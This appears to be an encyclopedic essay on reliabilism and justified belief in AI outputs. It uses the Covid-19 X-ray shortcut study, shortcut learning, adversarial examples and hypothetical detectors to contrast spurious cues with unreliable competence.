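# Reliabilism and AI outputs that rest on spurious features or unreliable competence

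## Reliabilism and the problem of answers that rest on the wrong feature

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It holds that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, meaning a process that mostly leads to true beliefs. Philosophers first developed the theory for eyesight, memory and reasoning. Some now apply it to beliefs people form by reading an AI system's output, which is difficult because a system can give correct answers at a high rate by relying on features that have little or nothing to do with what it is meant to detect.

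### The Covid-19 X-ray detectors

In the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups published neural networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) built similar networks to find out what such detectors responded to.

Covid-19 was new and X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the published detectors were trained on datasets that combined images from two unrelated sources. DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset the same way. Their positive images, 408 radiographs from 262 patients, came from an online repository whose maintainers had gathered them from journal figures and websites. Their negative images, 112,120 radiographs from 30,805 patients, came from a single American hospital, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health.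 The source of an image therefore always matched its diagnosis, which the team call near worst-case confounding. Any feature that distinguished the two sources, such as a style of lettering, also distinguished the Covid-19 images from the rest.

They then tested the detectors twice, once on images held back from the same collection and once on a second collection from Valencia in Spain, with 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. The detectors did very well on the first test but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the team worked, loosely described this as a halving of accuracy. The team measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.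 Guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy would have been a misleading measure because a program that always answered "no Covid-19" would have been right on more than 99% of the first collection.

The drop also appeared in reverse, with detectors trained on the Valencia images doing well on held-back Valencia images but badly on the American and online ones. This surprised the team, who had expected images from a single region to contain fewer misleading cues.

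Performance can fall on outside data for reasons other than reliance on the wrong feature, and the team checked some of them. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain the fall. The labels were another possible cause. Journal figures tend to show lungs with visible disease, while the Valencia labels were based on laboratory tests, so some Valencia positives may have shown no signs of it. The team relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, but the gap remained.

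To see what the detectors used instead, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The maps often highlighted the laterality marker (a small label that identifies the left or right side of the body), along with arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely look at any of these for Covid-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs too, so the detectors may have used some real signs of disease as well as irrelevant features.

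Saliency maps are suggestive at best, and editing the images gave more convincing evidence. When the team swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the detector's log odds of Covid-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. If these are natural logarithms, the rise multiplied the odds by about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the reported p-values, none of these changed the positive image's log odds as much as the marker swap did, and only four changed the negative image's log odds more. Shoulders sat at the upper border in the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones, and moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners also raised its log odds, by 6.57. These results from individual images show that markers and posture affected the output, but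 they don't measure how much of the overall performance depended on them.

The team infer, plausibly, that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and part of what remained could have come from cues that both collections share. Patient position, for example, differed between positives and negatives in both. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from a new hospital, though the team did not show that the Covid-19 detectors used this information. A good score in a new hospital therefore does not prove that a detector responds to the disease.

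Later work suggests that the problem affects some datasets and not others. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that it also occurs outside Covid-19 and across model architectures, and that more data does not necessarily help. Careful curation seems to matter more. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, but no such differences in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was BIMCV, the source of the Valencia positives in DeGrave and colleagues' study. This is compatible with their finding, because they had paired those positives with negatives from a separate repository.

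### How a model comes to use such features

A detector of this kind learns from many images, each labelled with the correct answer. It starts as a network with a very large number of adjustable values. The training program feeds the network a small batch of images, compares the outputs with the labels, and shifts each value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the Covid-19 study, each batch held 16 images, and training ran through the whole set 30 times.

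Training strengthens the network's response to whichever pattern of pixels lowers the error, whether that pattern is a cloudy patch in the lung or a letter in the corner. If the letter matches the label nearly every time, while the cloudy patch is faint or missing in some infected patients, the letter is the better predictor. It is then a spurious feature, one that goes with the right answer in some set of cases without being suitably connected to what makes that answer right. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Vandenburgh (2023) traces the risk of relying on such features to the fact that developers generally train models for accuracy and not for a causal grasp of the task, though he allows that training for accuracy can sometimes produce reliance on the right features too.

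Some of these features are less plainly irrelevant than a letter. In the Allen School announcement, DeGrave gives the example of a system that infers Covid-19 from a patient's apparent old age, because the disease is more common among older people. The association is real, but a physician doesn't expect an X-ray reading to rest on it.

The standard safeguard in machine learning, which is to test a model on data kept out of training (the test set), does not catch the problem. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* what this test achieves. Suppose that pairs of an image X and its correct label Y are drawn at random from a probability distribution P. The accuracy of a model f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair from P, and the success rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, but only for P. Test images from the same two piles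 carry the same markers as the training images, so a detector that responds to markers passes the test. The images in Valencia come from a different distribution, so the test result no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate of the detector's accuracy there.

Some methods weaken a model's dependence on a confounding feature, but Janizek told the Allen School that they fail when the association is perfect. This is because, if the data contain no Covid-19 patient from the American hospital, training won't penalise a model for treating "from that hospital" as "not infected".

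### Belief, justification and knowledge

A doctor who reads "Covid-19" on a detector's screen and accepts it has a belief, in the philosopher's sense, because she takes it to be true that her patient is infected. A belief is justified if it has the standing that beliefs get from careful observation but not from guesswork, bias or wishful thinking. Most philosophers think a justified belief can still be false.

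Knowledge requires truth and, on the usual view, justification. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, mentions a person who believes for no good reason that the number of stars is even. If the number happens to be even, the belief is true, but the person does not know that the number is even. Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has good grounds for a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is.

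Philosophers disagree about what can make a belief justified. Internalists consider only what the believer has access to, such as her experiences and the reasons she could bring to mind. Externalists also count facts she may be unaware of. Beddor's example is eyesight, which is a reliable guide to nearby objects in our world but would not be in a world full of mirages, however similar the two worlds looked. For an externalist, two people can have the same experiences while only one of them has a justified belief. Two doctors might read the same word on identical screens after studying equally favourable test reports, even though one doctor's detector responds to lungs and the other's responds to lettering. An internalist will judge the two doctors alike, but an externalist may judge them differently.

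Reliabilism is externalist, and its classic statement is Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper *What Is Justified Belief?* Goldman wanted to explain justification without using that notion or close relatives such as "warranted" or "has good grounds". He allowed himself terms like "true", "causes" and, in certain senses, "probable". His basic principle is roughly that a person's belief at a given time is justified if it results from a reliable process of belief formation. For inference, he adds that the input beliefs must themselves be justified and that the process must tend to yield truths from true premises.

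The word "results" matters because good grounds justify a belief only if the belief results from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes something from which p follows but comes to believe p by wishful thinking. His belief in p is unjustified because his good grounds played no part in forming it. Similarly, an X-ray can show clear signs of infection that contribute nothing to a detector's output.

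Goldman deliberately left open how reliable a process must be, because he thought the ordinary concept of justification was vague and saw no need for a threshold sharper than the concept itself. The share of true beliefs a process produces must be well above one half but need not reach 100%.

"Reliable" has two senses, and the X-ray detectors show how a process can be reliable in one but not the other. In the frequency sense, it refers to a track record, the share of true beliefs that the process has in fact produced. In the propensity sense, it also covers what the process would produce in circumstances that have not occurred. A detector that responds to markers can have an excellent track record in a hospital where the markers happen to match the diagnoses, but its accuracy would collapse if the radiographers changed their labels. Anyone who prefers the propensity sense must still say which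 unrealised circumstances count, and reliabilists disagree about that.

Vandenburgh points out that if a user simply accepts what a model reports, the user's chance of forming a true belief equals the model's accuracy over the relevant situations. That makes reliabilism an obvious theory to try on AI outputs, and computational reliabilism, a version for algorithms, relies on outside signs of reliability instead of inspecting how the algorithm works. But a high rate of true beliefs can be easy to achieve. Vandenburgh observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that hardly ever reports it will nearly always be right, whether or not its outputs have any connection with the disease. Goldman's principle concerns only how often the process succeeds, not which features it uses.

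Virtue reliabilism, which emerged in the mid-1980s and whose leading defender is Ernest Sosa, focuses on the believer's competence rather than on the process that produces the belief. A competence is a stable disposition to succeed at a task under appropriate conditions. On this view, knowledge is true belief that the believer reaches through her own competence, so a true belief reached by luck is not knowledge.

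DeGrave thought that clinical use of the Covid-19 detectors was rare or nonexistent, although at least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. Suppose a doctor relies on such a detector, and it gives the right answer because of a marker. Is her belief that the patient has Covid-19 justified, given that she has seen good test results and knows nothing about the marker? Does she, the developers or the detector deserve credit for the correct diagnosis? If the next patient's marker leads to a wrong answer and she sends an infected person home, may we blame her for trusting the output, the hospital for installing the system, or the developers for training it on two sets of images that could be told apart by any difference in lettering?

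## Spurious features, legitimate cues and unreliable competence

A detector that responds to a letter in the corner of an X-ray is plainly using the wrong feature. It is harder to say why that feature is wrong, because all perception and measurement rely on cues. A thermometer shows the temperature by the height of a column of liquid, and a radiologist diagnoses an infection from a pale patch on a film. Neither the height nor the patch is the thing of interest, so relying on a cue can't be a fault in itself.

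Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, takes from the philosopher Peter Graham the example of young birds that recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak. The method works well in the nest, though a cardboard cutout can mislead the birds in a laboratory. Few people would conclude that the birds never really recognise their parents, even though the spot is only a sign of a parent, as a letter is only a sign of an infection. An account of spurious features should explain why the spot is a good cue and the letter a bad one, or else accept that the two are more alike than they seem.

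### Causes and stable correlations

Researchers use "spurious" to mean different things. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers and recorded the objections in each to the correlations it called spurious. The most common objection, found in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it was harmful (28%) and that a person would not use it (18%). A single paper could contain several of these objections. Only 12 papers used the definition from statistics, which is based on causation. Harm is a reason to avoid a feature whether or not it is spurious, and Bell and Wang argue that relevance depends on what the researchers expected of the model. That leaves causation, stability, human acceptance and the designers' intentions as possible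 criteria.

In statistics a correlation is spurious if it has no causal basis. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, names the two usual sources as coincidence and an outside variable that affects both sides. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for classifiers, concerns features that often occur with a class but neither cause it nor result from it. Both conditions matter in diagnosis, because a cloudy patch doesn't cause an infection but does result from one, and so is not spurious. The lettering in the Covid-19 datasets is spurious by this criterion, because the images' sources accounted for both the letters and the labels.

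It also rules out some good cues. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Neither affects the other, but someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light. The beak spot seems similar, because having a red spot doesn't make a bird a parent.

Some bad cues pass a test that requires only a causal link to the disease. Suppose that nurses stick a marker on the films of patients who arrive with a cough. The illness causes the cough, and the cough prompts the nurse to add the marker. A detector that reads the marker therefore has a causal link to the disease, but the doctor learns from it only what the nurse had already noticed.

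Stability is central to the best-known definition in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions, such as real use. In its example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. People intended the network to go by shape, but at least two other rules also fit these pictures: going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network learned to go by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the arrangement changed.

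But every correlation fails somewhere. The red spot, for example, fails on cardboard. Bell and Wang observe that no model can work on all possible data, so anyone who demands stability has to specify the settings in which it should hold, and researchers rarely do. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of Covid-19 lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Those symptoms were effects of the disease, so doctors who had relied on them were not using a shortcut.

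A stable correlation can also mislead a system. Bell and Wang give the example of online abuse, which targets minority groups so often that the mention of such a group predicts abuse. A filter that relies on this correlation will remove harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

Perhaps a feature is spurious if people would not accept it as a reason for the answer. Nobody who knows about lungs would accept "there is a letter in the corner" as a reason to diagnose Covid-19. Research on adversarial examples challenges this idea most directly. These are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer.

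Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because classifiers use patterns that do predict the answer. Many researchers had treated these examples as flukes of training or of high-dimensional data. In a task with two classes, the correct label y is either +1 or −1, and a feature f is a function that gives each image x a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to be high for one class and low for the other. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging change to each image within a small fixed limit. Useful features that fail this second condition are predictive but fragile.

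To test whether such features could support classification by themselves, the team slightly altered ordinary photographs until a standard network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" while still looking exactly like a dog, so the labels in the new training set looked wrong to humans. The team trained fresh classifiers on this set and tested them on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

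On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, these classifiers were right 63.3% of the time when the team chose the new labels at random. Ordinary training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give about 10%. Some visible information may have leaked into the random version and helped a little. Such leakage can't explain the result of a stricter version, in which the team replaced each class with another according to a fixed rule. Anything a person could see in the pictures then pointed to the wrong answer, and the classifiers still scored 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, in the sense that the features involved are fragile only by a standard of similarity that people have chosen.

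Later work has narrowed this conclusion without overturning the experiment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested how useful the fragile features are to networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. They divided the accuracy a network reached with only one kind of feature by its accuracy with the full images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across four training methods was 0.307 for the fragile features and 0.791 for the robust ones. They call the fragile features shortcuts tied to one way of learning. These results are good evidence that the fragile features carry less general information about the objects. They don't show that the features' correlation with the labels is an accident, since the features did predict the labels of ordinary photographs.

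*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides fragile features into two kinds. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are tied to patterns people recognise, while others respond to dataset artefacts unrelated to the recognisable patterns. If that is right, the patterns people can't see include both faint signs of the real object and something much like the hospital's lettering. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) report no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. They suggest that superposition is a major part of it, perhaps the main part. In superposition, a network packs more features into its internal representation than the representation has dimensions. On that view, much of the fragility comes from how networks store features, whatever the features are.

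*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) connects the dispute to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", yet only the second seems fit to project onto future emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the properties that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner says this gives us some reason to trust the features we find natural but no proof that the others are useless for prediction. A network that predicts how proteins fold may depend on patterns no human can grasp. Buckner adds that a predictive pattern can still be an artefact, as a lens flare is in a photograph, and that machine learning lacks a theory for telling artefacts from real but alien features.

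People's acceptance of a feature is therefore weak evidence about whether it is spurious. People also accept bad reasons, and Bell and Wang note that developers sometimes want a system because it will not share human biases.

### What the task leaves free to vary

Geirhos and colleagues contrast a shortcut with the "intended solution", and concede that which solution is intended depends on the observer. In their example, rats with poor colour vision seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, but they were smelling the paint. Smell was an excellent cue for getting through the maze, and was a shortcut only in relation to what the experimenters wanted to study.

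Bell and Wang make a similar point with a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photograph shows a person holding up a fish and is labelled "tench". The list of possible labels includes "tench" but not "angler" or "person", so only the pixels of the fish count as relevant. If the list included "angler" or "person", the pixels of the person would count too.

An unintended feature can be legitimate, though. A network might respond to a genuine sign of disease that no radiologist had noticed, and its designers could hardly have intended it to use that sign. Buijsman calls designers' intentions a "fickle" standard when he discusses the circumstances in which a system should count as reliable. The makers of GPT-3, an early large language model, probably meant to build a bigger version of its predecessor and were surprised by how many tasks it could do. He thinks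 it would be odd if their surprise made users unjustified in relying on it for those tasks.

Intentions are better suited to defining the task than to identifying which features are suitable. Once a hospital has decided which patients a detector is for and what it should detect, whether a cue is suitable is largely a matter of fact. A cue is suitable if its connection to the right answer holds across the cases the task covers, and spurious if that connection depends on something that can vary among those cases, such as a hospital's labelling habits.

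This account fits most of the examples. The red spot is a good cue for a nestling because the anatomy of the species ties it to the parents, and a nestling's task doesn't include dealing with cardboard. The early Covid-19 symptoms were good cues that went out of date. The mention of a minority group is a spurious cue for abuse because a filter also has to handle harmless posts. The account also explains why a detector's training doesn't excuse its reliance on a marker. Natural selection presumably tuned the birds to red spots because the spots went with parents, and training tunes a detector to a marker because the marker went with the illness, but the two cases differ in what links the cue to what it indicates.

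A harder case is a pneumonia detector that Zech and colleagues studied in 2018, which both Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang discuss. The network had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, recognising the hospital gave reasonably good predictions. The rate of a disease at a hospital is real evidence that a doctor ought to consider. But she wants to learn from an X-ray which of her own hospital's patients are ill, and the token can't help with that. If she has already allowed for the rate, the output may also lead her to count it twice.

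Someone still has to decide which cases a task covers, and Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on who is judging. That seems too strong, because the choice of task doesn't determine whether the marker will accompany the illness in the next hospital. But they are right that whether a cue counts as spurious can change with the task. If a detector were meant for only one hospital, and something lasting there linked the marker to the illness, the marker would begin to look like the beak spot.

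### Three detectors in two hospitals

A hypothetical example shows how the quality of a cue differs from a detector's success rate. Three detectors examine chest X-rays in two hospitals, and half the patients in each hospital are ill.

Detector A relies on the lungs and is right 95% of the time everywhere. Detector B also relies on the lungs, but erratically, and is right 75% of the time everywhere. Detector C outputs "ill" exactly when a marker appears on the film. In Hospital One, the marker matches the patient's condition in 95% of cases, present when the patient is ill and absent when the patient is healthy. In Hospital Two, the marker is unrelated to illness.

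A conflict case is one in which the marker points to the wrong answer. C is wrong in every such case by construction. A and B ignore the marker, so their scores stay the same.

| Detector | Hospital One | Hospital Two | Conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads the lungs well | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| B, reads the lungs erratically | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C, follows the marker | 95% | 50% | 0% |

Suppose Hospital One tests 2,000 patients. The marker matches the truth for 1,900 of them and conflicts with it for 100. C gets the 1,900 right and the 100 wrong. A also makes 100 errors, but they are scattered across both groups, with 95 among the matching films and 5 among the conflicting ones. The two detectors have the same score, so the hospital could not choose between them by counting correct answers. Yet they give different answers for 190 patients, and each is right about 95 of those.

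If it had to choose between B and C on the same basis, it would choose C, which leads by 20 percentage points. So a detector that uses no feature of the disease can be highly reliable in a hospital where one that uses the right features is not very reliable. In Hospital Two, B performs exactly as before but leads C by 25 points.

C's correct answers in Hospital One are cue-driven successes, meaning that they depend on a spurious feature and happen to be right. B has an unreliable competence, an ability that draws on the right features but often fails. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar contrast between two students. Bob has learned the history book by rote and does well in a multiple-choice exam. Alice has tried to understand the subject but struggles in the exam, so Bob would look like the better historian on grades alone.

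The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If B's mistakes vary independently from one reading to the next, the hospital can run it several times on the same film and take the majority answer, which would be right about 84% of the time with three readings and about 90% with five. Repetition doesn't help C, because it gives the same answer each time. A sharper image of the lungs might also help B, but even a perfect one wouldn't help C.

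### Models that use both kinds of feature

Real models are seldom as pure as A or C. DeGrave and colleagues' saliency maps, for instance, sometimes highlighted the lungs as well as the markers. People also use context. Geirhos and colleagues note that we recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. But our judgements suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. *Spawrious* therefore counts reliance on a spurious feature as harmful when that feature alone can produce the answer, with no object of that class in the picture.

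A model can also go wrong by relying on only part of the right evidence. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals, so it would be odd to class it with a letter on an X-ray. The networks go wrong because they classify the animal by its texture and give little weight to its shape.

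Two variations on the invented detectors show how much mixed cases can differ. The first is a detector that reads the lungs as accurately as A does on a random 60% of films and follows the marker on the other 40%. In Hospital One it scores 95%, like A and C. In Hospital Two it scores 77%, because it is right on 95% of the films where it reads the lungs and on half of the rest. B scores almost the same there, at 75%, so a modest score in a new hospital could come from an unreliable competence or from a reliable one that the detector often bypasses for a shortcut. The difference is larger on conflict cases, where the mixed detector scores 57% and B scores 75%.

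Another model might weigh both features on every film. Its lung reading is only as good as B's, and it learned how much weight to give each feature at Hospital One. There the marker is right 19 times for every time it is wrong, the lung reading is right only 3 times for every time it is wrong, and their errors are unrelated. If the marker suggests "ill" and the lungs suggest "healthy", the odds still favour "ill" by 19 to 3, or just over 6 to 1. If both suggest "ill", the odds are 57 to 1. The lung reading changes the model's confidence on every film, but the verdict always agrees with the marker. In Hospital Two the model's verdicts are right half the time, though its confidence still varies with the lung reading.

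## What process reliabilism says about such outputs

Process reliabilism, Goldman's form of the theory, evaluates the type of process that formed a belief. When a doctor uses a detector, that process starts with the film and ends when she reads the screen and accepts what it shows. It includes more than the detector's computation because the detector's output is not her belief. Her habits are also part of the process. For instance, if she overrules the detector whenever she is sure of her own reading, the share of true beliefs depends on her skill as well as the detector's accuracy.

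### Testimony, instrument reading or something new

Philosophers disagree about whether the process by which the doctor learns from the detector is testimony, like learning from a colleague, or instrument reading, like checking a thermometer. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can testify, and points out that the way people treat a source of knowledge often has social and legal consequences. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss a middle position called quasi-testimony, on which devices can testify under some conditions even though they differ from people.

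Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, reaches the instrument view by elimination, using examples such as traffic warnings from Google Maps. Believing a warning isn't remembering. It isn't simply perceiving either, because seeing the screen justifies at most the belief that an app is displaying a message. The algorithm does most of the inferring, and the user deserves neither credit nor blame for that part. The app can't testify, because it has no beliefs and no intention to communicate. That leaves what Sosa calls instrumental belief, which people also form with calculators and compasses. Sosa requires that the instrument be built and placed so that it would not easily give a false result in its field.

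The choice of label doesn't change how often the doctor's beliefs are true, but it may affect whether she needs reasons to trust her source. Many philosophers think a hearer may believe a speaker by default, but Grindrod argues that nobody is entitled to believe an app by default. Suppose an app appears on Bertrand's phone and reports that someone in California has read his article and was not impressed. Bertrand knows nothing about who made the app or how it works. He doesn't seem justified in believing the report just because the app displayed it.

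According to Grindrod, a user can get the missing reasons from past success with the app, from a trusted person's word, or from the thought that the makers designed it to be reliable and would not otherwise have released it. The last reason looks weak for medical detectors, because the developers of the Covid-19 detectors also designed them to be reliable and had good test scores.

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede 2022) holds that none of the familiar categories fits deep learning. A good score on a test set is not enough by itself, because training can produce many networks that score equally well in testing but behave very differently in use, as detectors A and C do.

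Duede then compares deep networks with two kinds of instrument. A Geiger counter relies on a physical process in which radiation, under the right conditions, has to produce an electric charge in the tube. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, as Galileo did with his telescopes. A deep network is a mathematical function, and no law of nature guarantees that its outputs match the world. A computer simulation is more like a deep network, but scientists trust simulations because they know which principles they apply and when those principles hold. They can write down every step of a deep network's calculation without knowing what principle, if any, it follows.

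Experts are no better as a model for trust in neural networks. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Duede argues that even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them in that way. Current explanation methods estimate how the output would change if the input changed, and people must guess the rest. Duede concludes that trust in these models can be justified, but that it needs a new category of reliability, perhaps based on experiments on the models. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, likewise denies that beliefs acquired from conversational systems are based on testimony, and introduces a separate class of technology-based beliefs.

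Duede's argument is compatible with process reliabilism because the two concern different beliefs. Duede asks what justifies scientists in believing that a model is reliable. For Goldman, a doctor's belief that her patient is ill must come from a reliable process to be justified, but the doctor does not also need a justified belief about that process.

### The argument for justification

Applied to cue-driven outputs, the theory gives a short argument:

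1. If a type of process yields mostly true beliefs, the beliefs it forms are justified, unless the believer has information that defeats them.
2. Where a cue nearly always goes with the truth, accepting the outputs of a detector that follows the cue yields mostly true beliefs.
3. So beliefs formed in that way can be justified there.

Goldman set no exact threshold, but suppose a process must be right at least 90% of the time to produce justified beliefs. In Hospital One, doctors who accept the outputs of A or C have justified beliefs, but those who accept B's outputs do not, because B is right only 75% of the time. In Hospital Two, only A meets the threshold.

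The verdict applies to every belief the process forms, including the false ones. Among 2,000 patients in Hospital One, a doctor who relies on C ends up with 100 false beliefs that are justified. A doctor who relies on B ends up with 1,500 true beliefs, none of them justified. Beliefs based on B could be justified if the hospital took the majority of seven independent readings, which would be right about 93% of the time. The doctor would then be using a different process with the same detector.

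Many people will dislike the verdict on C. One point in its favour is that the marker carries information in Hospital One. A doctor who knew about the 95% match, and had good evidence that it would last, could justifiably infer the illness from the marker without a detector. It would be strange if the same inference became worthless when a machine performed it. But it counts against the verdict that our doctor doesn't know she is relying on a marker and thinks the detector has examined the lungs.

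The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Whether accepting C's outputs yields mostly true beliefs depends on which cases count. Most of the objections below target the premise that reliability suffices for justification. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Vallor and Wu, 2020) distinguishes epistemic from moral justification and claims that people often rely on this premise without noticing.

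### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended computational reliabilism, a version of the theory for computer simulations. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. By this Durán means that the system has a propensity to produce such outputs over an appropriate range of cases. To achieve this, people must have specified, coded, implemented and maintained the system in accordance with a range of reliability indicators.

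The indicators are practices and standards that give a system a claim to reliability, much as the laws of optics, a trained observer and a critical scientific community do for a microscope. Durán sorts them into three types:

- **Technical performance** covers how people build, test and maintain the algorithm. For example, developers can compare its predictions of how a disease will progress with the records of earlier patients. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, lacked such indicators: its makers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
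- **Scientific practice** covers how well the algorithm incorporates expert knowledge and accepted theory. BenevolentAI, a system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, used a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a twin that picks the same drug by data analysis alone. Researchers could not accept the twin's output until they had connected it with medical knowledge and run clinical trials.
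- **Social construction of reliability** covers debate, replication and criticism after the outputs appear. When other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, the researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system's recommendation.

None of these requires anyone to understand how the algorithm works internally. Durán contrasts his view with transparency, which justifies an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. For instance, if a system predicts flu, an explanation tool called LIME can highlight the patient's sneezing and headache as the symptoms behind the prediction. Durán objects that people often can't survey everything relevant inside an algorithm, and that justifying an output by the functions that computed it would be circular.

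Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.954. Durán treats this as being right about 95% of the time, although the two measures differ. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that overfitting did not produce the original result. Durán replies that they had no justification for believing anyone a criminal on the basis of facial traits, however accurate the classifier was, because the classifier had no connection with any theory of crime.

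This goes beyond Goldman's principle, which requires only a high enough rate of true beliefs. A technical indicator may also reveal little. The random-label check can show that the photographs contained some pattern that correlated with the real labels, but not which pattern. Detector C would pass it too, because a marker can't predict labels assigned at random.

Whether the indicators would expose C depends on which ones a hospital applies. Accuracy on Hospital One's films would not expose it. Durán's technical indicators also include the use of data from outside the original distribution and tolerance to a change of domain. A test in Hospital Two would expose C, but a test in a third hospital with the same labelling habits as Hospital One would not. Social scrutiny could also expose C if somebody undertook it, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the Covid-19 detectors.

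The scientific indicators seem best suited to the job, since a rule about markers contains no medical knowledge. But a neural network like A needn't contain any explicit medical theory either, so someone has to look inside A and C, or edit the films, to see that A responds to lungs and C to markers. Durán's charge of circularity doesn't count against this, because examining a detector's inner workings can show that its output has nothing to do with the disease, even if it can't prove the output correct. Durán allows in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could use them to argue that the face classifier ignored scientifically relevant features.

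He also accepts that a system can be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose outputs often failed to match the best judgement of local clinicians in South Korea and Denmark. By that standard, C could count as locally reliable in Hospital One. Part of the definition supports this, because C's outputs there are true most of the time, but part counts against it, because nobody built C in accordance with the scientific indicators.

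### Counting teamwork as an indicator

A recent proposal adds evidence about how doctors and detectors perform together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, judge the reliability of the whole interaction, so that a patient or regulator can ask whether to accept the team's verdict. The team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its error is smaller than that of either partner alone:

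L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity, a human-AI team's record of outperforming both partners working alone, as evidence of reliability, not as reliability itself. A team can be reliable without it, since no team can beat a perfect AI system, and two poor judges can do slightly better together and still be poor. They also cite evidence that complementarity is hard to achieve. In Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, teams often beat humans alone but on average did not beat the better of the two partners.

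A detector that uses the wrong feature can even complement a doctor better than one that uses the right feature. Suppose a doctor is certain about 20% of films and always right about those, and is right about 75% of the others, which makes her right about 80% overall. She overrules the detector only when she is certain. If the marker is as accurate on clear films as on unclear ones, she and detector C would be right 96% of the time in Hospital One, more often than either alone. Detector A relies on the appearance of the lungs, as she does, so its errors may all fall on the films she finds unclear. She would then never correct it, and the pair would be right 95% of the time, the same as A alone.

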